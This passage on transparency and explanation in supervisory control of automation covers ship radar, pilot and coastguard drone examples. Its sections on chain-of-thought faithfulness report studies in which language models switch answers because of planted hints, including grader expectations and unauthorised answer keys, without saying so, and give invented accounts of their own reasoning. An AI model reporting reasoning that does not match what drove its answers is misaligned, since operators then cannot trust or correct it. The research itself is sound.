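The maritime radar display adds information more gradually than the nuclear displays, which makes it easier to see what each addition does. According to Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the team observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know, then refined the display in workshops with five navigators. The interviews produced far more information than a screen could usefully show at once, so the team divided it into layers.

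The first layer shows the software's decision, including the planned track and whether the supervised ship will give way, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the software can avoid the collision. The next layer adds the analysis behind the decision. It marks the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, and shows where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre. The last layer adds the input: every object the software has detected, how it has classified each one, and whether its sensors are working.

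Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret 16 traffic situations (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). In the simpler situations the ship could turn freely, while in the more complex ones obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres. The experiment used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

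A more transparent display improved navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic worsened every result except one: navigators with a more transparent display still understood the software's reasoning well. However, they took longer to understand the software's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning.

A workload rating does not measure this extra reading time, because people can find a display easy to use and still take longer to read it. The delay would rarely matter to a navigator whose display plans in steps of six minutes, but it could matter a great deal to a pilot whose aircraft trims its nose down again five seconds after each correction. The paper advises care in time-critical uses.

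The navigators also had only one job, interpreting what the software showed them. They did not have to keep a lookout, answer the radio or run a plant, so the experiment cannot show which duties the additional layers would have distracted them from.

### The Army's pilots

In a study reported in November 2025, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested a live display on people busy with other tasks. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised pilots' workload and the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays as the default in flight. However, the report's detailed results contradict much of this.

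Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks. They responded to warning lights, set radio frequencies, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. The software continuously estimated their workload from the demands of these tasks. In "voluntary" sessions, it coloured a switch to suggest automating a task when the estimate rose too high, or handing one back when the estimate fell too low, and the pilot decided whether to make the change. In "forced" sessions, the software made these changes itself.

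With the opaque display, pilots saw only the switches. The transparent display added a panel that plotted their estimated workload against the limits that triggered a change, and gave them some control over how the software made decisions. Each pilot flew all four combinations, for 10 minutes each. The simulation froze from time to time while pilots answered questions that tested their awareness.

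The table below shows the averages for the main measures. The Army report lists the multitasking and monitoring scores as negative numbers, so that a higher value always means more workload. The table lists them as positive numbers, and higher is better for every measure except self-rated workload.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
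| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring of warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Projection, multitasking and monitoring were all clearly better with the transparent display, although the summary describes them as worse. Multitasking and monitoring were the only two of the ten workload measures that differed reliably between the displays; the pilots' own ratings, heart measurements and pupil size did not. These figures provide no good evidence that the transparent display raised workload.

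The authors probably misinterpreted their combined scores. They added up the awareness measures, weighting each differently to find what best distinguished the two displays. The opaque display scored higher, which they took to mean better comprehension and projection. But projection had a negative weight, so poor projection raised the total. The workload measures have a similar problem. The authors interpreted a high combined score as efficient multitasking, although they had already reversed the multitasking score. The table could also contain an error, but the weight on projection agrees with the table and not with the summary.

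The drop in comprehension is consistent with the authors' conclusion, and almost all of it occurred when the software changed the tasks by itself. For one comprehension question, pilots had to say which tasks had been automated in the previous round. The panel showed workload and limits, which would not have helped them answer. Pilots who had set the switches themselves had a good chance of remembering. When the software set the switches, pilots had to notice the change, and the panel was one more thing to look at. Eye tracking showed that pilots looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often with the panel on screen, which fits this explanation, although their scores on those tasks did not reliably change.

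The gain in projection also warrants some caution because one question asked how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload. A pilot could answer that well without knowing what the automation would do next.

### Why the results differ

With the Army figures corrected, the results for live displays are better than they appear in the report's summary, but two are still negative. The nuclear crews missed more deviations when they had the agent screens, and the Army pilots understood less in the forced sessions.

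The position of the information is an obvious possible explanation. The component-level displays showed much of it beside the equipment concerned, and the radar display showed it over the traffic, whereas the agent screens and the Army panel were separate from the main task. But the first two nuclear experiments also had some separate screens, so separation cannot be the whole explanation.

A better explanation may be how closely information about the automation matches what the operator has to watch anyway. A crew that reads that a controller is opening a valve also learns something about the valve, and the planned track on the radar shows where the ship will be. A list of completed steps in a start-up procedure is less useful for spotting a faulty pump, and a graph of a pilot's estimated workload gives no information about the fuel tanks. Operators have to look away from their work to read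 displays like these last two, and what they learn compensates less for the interruption. No experiment has yet isolated this factor by giving the same crews both kinds of information in the same place.

How researchers measure awareness also affects the results. Some ask people to rate their own awareness after the task, while others freeze the task to ask questions and check the answers against the facts. In one study in the 2022 review, on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, transparency improved participants' scores on the freeze questions but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings partly measure confidence. The second nuclear experiment used ratings to find that awareness improved, so its faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence that the display helped.

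Even objective questions can cover different things. The navigators had to understand the software's reasoning, which some of the displays showed, so it is unsurprising that they did better with those displays. In the third nuclear experiment, the awareness test concerned the plant process, while the new screens described the automation. A display can therefore improve a crew's awareness of the automation without improving their awareness of the plant, and they need both if they have to take over.

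## Explaining decisions afterwards

Operators may not discover a gap in their mental model until the system does something unexpected. One windy afternoon, the coastguard's planner recalls Heron from an unfinished search with 25 minutes of battery left, although the flight home normally takes 9. The live display shows the recall and the route. The operator sends Kite to finish the search. An hour later, with the boat safely in harbour, the operator asks why Heron came back so early.

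### How an explanation helps the next time

The operator expected one thing and saw another, so their question helps identify which part of their mental model is probably wrong. The planner then has to select which reasons to give, because it used hundreds of figures that afternoon, including tide times, radar positions and camera settings, but two are enough for an answer. A new forecast of headwinds had raised the estimated flight time home from 9 minutes to 20, and the last search area would have taken another 8, so Heron did not have enough battery for both.

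The operator had assumed that the flight home always takes 9 minutes and now knows that it depends on the wind. That knowledge comes too late for the search that just ended, but the next time the wind picks up, the operator can expect an early recall, start with the area where the boat is most likely to be, and have Kite ready. The National Academies expect explanations to help mainly in this delayed way when work is fast-paced, because operators then have little attention to spare for them.

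Evidence for the delayed benefit is thin. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with a software teammate, some with explanations of its behaviour and some without. Those without explanations performed slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance, and workload did not differ. People who heard spoken explanations improved fastest, which the authors interpret as a sign that explanations help people build a mental model faster. However, all the groups reached about the same peak, so the group that improved fastest probably started lower, which makes it hard to tell whether its members learned faster.

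### Explanations and live displays

The table below contrasts a typical live display with a typical explanation.

| | Live display | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Present and coming operations | A decision or action in the past |
| Question | What is it doing, and what will it do next? | Why did it do that? |
| Place in the interface | On the working screen, ideally beside the equipment it concerns | In a reply to a question, a report or a debriefing |
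| What it changes in the person | Situation awareness now | The mental model they will use next time |

Some explanations do not fit the right-hand column. The coastguard's screen recommended Heron because Kite's camera could not find a boat in the dark. It showed this reason after the planner had made its choice but before the operator had, so the reason could affect that night's search as well as later ones. The National Academies also mention explanations that anticipate a question, which people often offer each other out of politeness. Sometimes the questioner wants to check the reasoning rather than learn from it, as a teacher does when asking a pupil to show their working.

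Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explanation by content instead of timing. "Transparency" here has the narrower sense of disclosing information, and explanation means clarifying what the system has disclosed. *Heron: returning* would be disclosure, and the sentence about headwinds would be explanation, whenever the operator read them. This distinction can be useful because an explanation can come before the action it explains. Verhagen's firefighting robot, for example, proposes its next destination, explains the choice and then drives there by itself.

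In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive situations, people also took on more moral responsibility when the software explained the possible consequences before a decision. An explanation given afterwards could not have had that effect on the decision.

### From rule traces to contrastive answers

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, could explain its advice by printing its rules. Each rule stated that if certain findings held, a certain conclusion was likely. When the program asked for a test result, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. According to the National Academies, such explanations improved people's trust and their insight into the system's reasoning.

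A complete trace is still a poor explanation. For Heron's recall, it would list every position check and tide calculation, and the operator would have to find the two lines that mattered. The operator would already know much of the rest, such as that an aircraft must have enough battery to get home. The National Academies cite Chakraborti and colleagues, who call such accounts "soliloquies". At best, a soliloquy gives people more than they wanted to know, and at worst it describes the reasoning in a form they cannot follow.

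People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation narrows the answer by comparing what happened with that alternative. The coastguard operator wanted to know why Heron had returned when it did rather than 8 minutes later, after searching the last area. To answer, the planner can calculate what would have happened if Heron had stayed, and report that it would have run out of battery 3 minutes from home. That answer, though correct, would not have helped if the operator had asked why the planner recalled Heron rather than another aircraft in the same search.

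Operators often don't say which alternative they have in mind. People clarify this in conversation, and the National Academies suggest that a system may have to do the same or keep a model of what its user knows and expects.

*Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) tested this approach with software that watches a player of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and infers the player's goal. Its explanations use the weight of evidence, a measure of how much more probable an observation would be under one hypothesis than another. If a push to the left is four times as probable when the player is heading for one square as for another, the push is a good answer to both "why this square?" and "why not that one?". Participants who saw these answers on an annotated picture trusted the software more than those who saw no explanation. This comparison cannot show whether contrasting one goal with another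 contributed to the increase in trust, since any explanation might have had the same effect.

### Explaining a learned model

MYCIN's traces were often tedious, but they listed the rules the program had actually applied. A neural network has no such rules to print, and the National Academies compare explaining such a network to explaining how to ride a bicycle.

One way round the problem is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. If the coastguard's planner were a network, engineers could run it on 10,000 past situations, record its recommendations, and fit a short set of rules that reproduces most of them. One rule might be *Recall if the headwind is above 40 km/h and the battery is below 30 minutes*. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* describes a project that builds surrogates and puts their reasons into words, using either sentence templates or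 a language model.

If the surrogate matched the network in 95% of situations, it would give a different decision in one in 20, and its reasons would not explain what the network did. Those cases may well include the surprising decisions that operators ask about. Even when the two agree, the network may have made the same recommendation for different reasons. Designers can avoid these problems by replacing the network with a model simple enough to read, but it may perform worse.

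### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the planner recalled Heron because a maintenance rule requires every aircraft to return by 17:00. There was also a headwind, so an explanation that cited it would sound right. But that explanation would leave the operator with a worse mental model of the planner, and they would be surprised again when the next recall came on a calm afternoon.

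An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the decision. Engineers could test the headwind explanation by running the planner again on the same data with calm weather. If the planner still recalled Heron, the explanation would be wrong. They could then change the clock to 15:00 and see whether that prevented the recall.

In recent work, researchers have mostly tested language models, which can write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People read these steps as an explanation of the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers on the technique and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning text as an account of how the model worked. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These figures are estimates because the team used a language model to classify the papers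 from excerpts.

Barez and colleagues give four conditions for a faithful explanation, which they illustrate with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated steps. It does not if the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies the 32 while appearing to calculate it.
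- Completeness: the explanation includes every factor that was critical to the answer. It can leave out the rest.
- Soundness: the steps follow the rules of good reasoning, such as logic or arithmetic.

The last condition, soundness, fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues say that all four are necessary, but also that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. An accurate account of a bad calculation would be unsound but still faithful, and an operator would need that account to find the mistake. It seems better to treat soundness as a property of the reasoning and judge the explanation by the other three conditions.

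Lindsey and colleagues' clearest example of an unfaithful account involves simple addition. They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts performed addition. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and so was the answer, so nothing in the exchange would have made a user suspicious. But a user who believed the explanation would look for the model's mistakes in the wrong place.

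### Testing with planted hints

Researchers cannot usually trace a model's internal activity in such detail, so they more often change the input and see whether the explanation mentions the change. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
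3. Keep the cases in which the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young judged acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any text that matched certain phrases about the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest. The table shows the rates for the five hints that added text to the question.

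| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
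| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the stricter overall measure, the models' reasoning did not acknowledge the hint for about three in ten changed answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size did not explain the differences. The models acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often.

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on the judge. The reasoning texts nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half presented the answer as depending on the professor's opinion. A text can mention the opinion, give an independent argument, and reach the same answer as the professor. This may mislead an operator more than not mentioning the opinion at all, because it suggests that the system considered the opinion and did not need it.

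In an earlier test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the tests. A percentage for how faithful a model is therefore means little without details of the hints and the judge used to measure it. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

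Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that the hint mattered. In a keyword count, words about the hint appeared in roughly 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a keyword count cannot distinguish suppression from brevity, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

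### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Replying to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network performs a great many operations at once, and any account in sentences has to omit most of them. A text that leaves out the hint may be incomplete and still describe steps that contributed to the answer.

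One study repeated the usual test on three small models, which failed it in at least 80% of cases in every setting. For the failures, the team then replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. In those cases the model had been using the text even though it did not mention the hint. In another test, the team made the models unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

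These results are good evidence that the stated steps often do some work. Their remaining argument is less convincing. They asked each model the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the others stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or was a black square marking an option, extra responses made little difference.

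Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if a model mentions the hint in 10 out of 100 responses, there is about an 84% chance that 16 of those responses drawn at random will include at least one mention. An operator normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten.

The distinction matters less to an operator who wants to predict the system's behaviour than to a researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning text has any connection with the answer. If a professor's opinion can change the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the operator will not expect the next professor's opinion to change the answer, whatever researchers call the omission.

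Planted hints are also unusually easy to mention, because they are separate pieces of text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted in models deciding on loan applications. A model trained to reason at length and a more conventional one each had three biases that affected their decisions but hardly ever appeared in their reasoning. In earlier tests with planted hints, reasoning models had mentioned the hints more often than conventional models did. The paper suggests that biases absorbed in training may be harder to put into words than a sentence in the prompt.

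*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from the parts that identified which source the model had followed, the reasoning texts for opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. Two texts about one question will share many words anyway, so the figure does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. But someone who read most of the steps would have had trouble guessing the final answer.

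### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. An operator wants something similar from a mental model.

In the researchers' main example, a model called Gemma reads a short program with a function that takes two values, named *max* and *min*, and returns a random number. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names may have misled it, since they suggest that 10 is the largest possible result. If so, Gemma should do better with neutral names. When the researchers renamed the values *a* and *b*, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

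The team automated this kind of investigation and used the results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. For each case, an AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictor's estimates compared with reading the conversation alone. Their output often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, an explicit statement of cause appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

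The predictor was another language model, so people might use the tools better or worse than it did. As the paper acknowledges, the method tests claims about behaviour and does not establish what happens inside the model. An operator usually does not need to know what happens inside if the predictions prove correct. For most users, the renamed values are a better explanation than an accurate list of the network's calculations.

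Training can also help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments, and the models became better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, including in kinds of cases the training had not covered. Training them to write open explanations gave mixed results.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

A faithful explanation can still be too slow or demanding to use. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation kept changing as people worked with an autonomous system. The experiment measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together. A format that improves one of these may worsen another, so a study that measured only one could easily favour the wrong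 format.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found trade-offs among explanation formats for cybersecurity analysts sorting alerts. Some analysts saw only the system's confidence in its assessment. Others read a written explanation, explored how different values would have changed the result, or used a mixture of formats. Exploring alternatives improved accuracy but took longer and produced the highest workload. Written explanations were fastest, but novices tended to trust them too much. The mixture gave better-calibrated trust than either written explanations or the confidence figure, with less workload than exploring alternatives alone.

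Detailed explanations seem most useful when the case is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI assistant, and their performance fell when the evidence was ambiguous. More advanced explanations helped most in those cases. In a clear case, a longer explanation probably adds little to what people can already see.

### How explanations raise trust without adding information

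Lee and See distinguish three ways people come to trust automation, and the National Academies apply them to explanations. The analytic way depends on understanding the automation's reasoning. An operator who reads that the headwind lengthened the flight home to 20 minutes can check this against the forecast and adjust their trust in the planner.

The affective route depends on how the exchange makes a person feel. A message such as *Sorry to interrupt your search. Heron is safe, and you made good progress* may make the operator feel better about the planner, although it doesn't explain the recall. The analogic route depends on resemblance to something the person already trusts. If the planner talks like an experienced pilot, the operator may give it some of the trust an experienced pilot would deserve. An explanation that uses unfamiliar mathematics can reduce trust even when it is correct.

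A single explanation can work by all three routes at once, so more trust does not show that people understand more. The National Academies cite work by Eiband and colleagues and by Nourani and colleagues as evidence that explanations can encourage over-reliance even when they contain no meaningful new information. Language models make it easier to produce such explanations by accident, because they write fluently in the vocabulary of almost any profession. The novice analysts who over-trusted explanations written in ordinary sentences may have been responding partly to the fluency.

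Explaining a decision does not always increase trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that people trusted a language-model planner about equally with and without explanations, once the analysis controlled for whether its plans were correct. The paper suggests that people may have cared mainly about correctness, or that the explanations may have revealed the planner's limits and made people more cautious. Trust ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but asking participants to predict what the planner would do in a new case would show whether they had learned anything about it.

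## When to give the information

An hour after the search ended, the coastguard operator learned why Heron had come back. The reason could instead have appeared on the live display as Heron turned round, or in a briefing that morning about flying in high winds. Human-factors researchers disagree about which of these times is best for busy people.

### Endsley's case for live information

Endsley argues in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that displays of the present and upcoming situation support awareness best, because learning systems change, which also limits how much training can help. If developers update the coastguard's planner on Monday, the operator can no longer predict its actions from what they knew last week, so the screen has to supply the information they need while the planner works. Conventional automation can cause the same problem, because suppliers can update it remotely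 and, as the National Academies note, with little notice to the operator.

The argument depends on the premises that the system changes faster than training can keep up and that the operator has enough attention left to read the display. The second premise is weaker, since people often bring in automation because they already have too much to do.

The first premise also gives only limited support for live information, because developers usually know about an update before they release it and could tell operators at the start of a shift what has changed. The National Academies call for research on quick ways to do this, perhaps by comparing the new behaviour with what the operator already understands. Operators need live information about things nobody could have known beforehand, such as a sensor that fails during the flight or a situation nobody planned for.

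### Miller's case for moving it

Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation, argues that operators who attend to the automation's reasoning have less attention for the rest of their work. If they use automation because they are overloaded, extra information reaches them when they have the least time to read it. Sometimes it cannot reach them in time, for example because an enemy is jamming a drone's radio or a spacecraft is too far away.

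Miller's solution, "displaced transparency", is to give much of the information before or after the action, when people have more time. Planning and training can cover the system's goals, methods and likely next steps, and debriefings can cover the reasons for what it did.

Suppose the coastguard operator approves this plan before Heron takes off:

- 22:45: fly to the search area.
- 22:54: start searching.
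- 23:14: if Heron has found the boat, circle above it for 10 minutes. Otherwise, fly home.

At 23:00 the operator can be fairly sure that Heron is searching, and knows why and what it will do next, without looking at the screen. The plan also shortens the messages Heron still needs to send. *Circling*, received at 23:14, means that Heron has found the boat. *4 minutes late*, received while Heron is on its way out, lets the operator adjust every later time.

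Miller explains the benefit with an idea from Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, who treat explanation as a way of reconciling two mental models. If two teammates understand the task the same way, neither has much to explain. If their understanding differs, a short question can show where. For example, an operator who asks *Why are you circling?* has probably missed the report that Heron found the boat.

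Studies of human teams give some support to Miller's 2018 argument, though he had not tested it on people working with machines when he made it. High-performing teams often communicate less than poorly integrated ones, probably because their members already know what the others will do. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participants and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average compared with control groups. But people in a debriefing can question each other and agree on what to do differently, and most software cannot yet do this as well as a colleague.

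Displaced transparency works best when the task follows a plan and the same people work with the same system again. It works badly when events depart from the plan and the operator does not find out. For example, if Heron turned back at 22:50 and its radio link failed, the plan would mislead the operator. Debriefings also come too late for the operator to correct the action under discussion.

Software updates can also make a good plan misleading. If Monday's update made Heron circle above any boat it found, not only the missing one, *Circling* would no longer mean what the operator thought.

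### How far apart the two positions are

Miller wants to keep some live information, and Endsley agrees that explanations can improve mental models. They disagree mostly about how many surprises a briefing can prevent and how much a live display burdens the person reading it.

The National Academies' committee tended to agree with Endsley about fast work, where it expected operators to base decisions mainly on live displays. When people have time to read explanations, it expected the explanations to affect decisions directly too. However, this was the committee's opinion, and it recommended research on which information to give before, during and after different kinds of operation.

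There is evidence that live information can save time. In experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, more transparent displays helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner when uncrewed aircraft met a hazard, and evaluate plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission faster. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, in which people chose between uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated recommender. With the more transparent display, people made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload.

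Miller assumes that reading about the automation takes effort away from the task. In these experiments, reading the display was largely how people did the task. The recommender's calculations covered the fuel use and travel times that people would otherwise have had to compare themselves. His argument applies more to an operator who has other duties. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not made up for the decision accuracy people lose when they have other tasks or are under severe time pressure.

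In a study by Kunze and colleagues, which the National Academies cite, showing how uncertain an automated system was helped people take over from it but also raised their workload. Whether such information is worth the extra workload depends on what else the person has to do at the time.

### Before the task or during it

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people information before the task in one experiment and added more during the task in another. In the first, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid another ship in 40 scenarios, 32 of which required a turn. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, an automated aid called Caskade recommended what to do, and the student had 8 seconds to respond. Caskade gave the right direction in 28 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn.

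The students had learned that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other one. The instructions told them that Caskade took this rule into account, along with safety and efficiency. A student who saw Caskade recommend a left turn could therefore infer that the other two factors had outweighed the rule.

The researchers compared the results with an earlier study in which Caskade had ignored the rule. Students now followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48%. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. This looks like a good result for a few sentences of instructions, but the comparison has several problems:

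- Caskade's algorithm changed along with the instructions, so either change could have affected how often students followed its advice.
- The paper's introduction puts the earlier figure for left turns at 63% instead of 48%. If that is the right baseline, compliance did not rise.
- The discussion of the first experiment reports that safety improved, while the general discussion reports that it did not.

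In the second experiment, all 56 students learned beforehand which factors Caskade used. Half also saw a percentage beside each recommendation, showing Caskade's confidence in it. The percentage made no reliable difference to how often students followed the advice to turn (75% with it, 72% without), to their trust, or to how far apart the ships passed.

Before the task, the students received information about which factors the aid used, and during it, about how confident the aid was. Because the content differed as well as the timing, the results don't show that information works better before a task than during it. A fair test of timing would give the same information to one group before the task and to another during it.

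The confidence figures were also not very informative. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right and showed 75% to 80% confidence. On the hardest, it was right 59% of the time but still showed 65% to 69%. Students in both groups followed the advice less often on harder problems, probably because they had learned from the feedback after each scenario that Caskade made more mistakes on them.

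*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) likewise found that confidence information did not help people use an aid more accurately, but a more transparent live display did. Pharmer's second result is therefore more likely due to a weakness of confidence figures than to a general problem with live information.

### Letting the operator choose

The simplest way to let operators decide when they have time for more information is to provide it on demand. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which some people requested information about an uncrewed vehicle's reasoning as they needed it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose opened the fuller information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than the other group, trusted the system more and were similarly accurate.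 Some of the time saved is unsurprising, since the other group could not skip anything.

Tatasciore and colleagues call this kind of design adaptable transparency. They expected it to improve accuracy because people who ask for information presumably think it is worth reading, and may read it more carefully.

The participants, all students, chose the better of two vehicles for each mission, with advice from a recommender that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the recommender gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the recommender rated better on each of these and how it had calculated the scores.

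In the first experiment, 73 people previewed each mission for 6 seconds, rated its difficulty, and chose either a basic or a fuller display. They chose the fuller one on 39% of missions, and tended to do so when they had rated the mission harder (an average of 5.5 on a 10-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the others). The stakes did not reliably affect their choice, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. In the second experiment, 88 people started each mission with the basic display and could open the fuller one at any time, which they did on 43% of missions.

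Letting people choose a display did not help them tell good advice from bad in either experiment. In the first, they accepted correct advice 91% of the time, compared with 88% when they had only the basic display, but they were also more inclined to agree with the recommender in general. They also reported higher workload, perhaps because choosing a display adds a small task.

The experiments were not an ideal test, because the fuller display did not reliably improve overall accuracy even when people had it on every mission, so choosing when to see it was unlikely to help much more. People also differed widely in how they used the display, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, 21 participants never opened it and 12 opened it every time, so fewer than two-thirds varied their choice.

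A more basic limitation of on-demand information is that people have to know when they need it. The participants could see that a mission was difficult, but an operator with an outdated mental model may see nothing unusual. The Lion Air pilots could not have asked for an explanation of MCAS, because they did not know it existed. On-demand information is useful for questions the operator already has, but the system should alert the operator to a change of mode or a departure from the plan without waiting for a request.

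### How much detail a person can use

Whenever the information arrives, someone has to decide how much of it to include. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. A good summary keeps the details that help a person predict what they need to know and drops the rest. The information-bottleneck method looks for the summary that maximises:

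I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

- X is the full description of the situation.
- Y is what the person needs to predict.
- Z is the summary they see.
- I(Y; Z) is the summary's informativeness, or how much it reveals about Y.
- I(X; Z) is its complexity, or how much of the original detail it keeps.
- β is the penalty for each unit of complexity.

Both quantities are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

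Suppose the coastguard's planner divides the sea into eight squares, in two rows of four, and gives each square points for how useful it would be to search. From west to east, the northern squares get 10, 8, 10 and 8 points. The southern squares get 2 each. The operator wants to know how many points one square has, and it is equally likely to be any of the eight. The table compares five possible maps, with β set to 0.2. The last column shows the average squared error if the operator guesses the average for each colour or label.

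| Map | Complexity | Informativeness | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.75 |
| Two colours, west and east | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 12.75 |
| Two colours, north and south | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Three colours, one for each number of points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Eight separate labels | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The three-colour map scores best. Eight labels add complexity without helping the operator predict the points any better, and the west-east map is simple but useless. If the operator had time for only one bit, the north-south map would be the best choice, with a small error.

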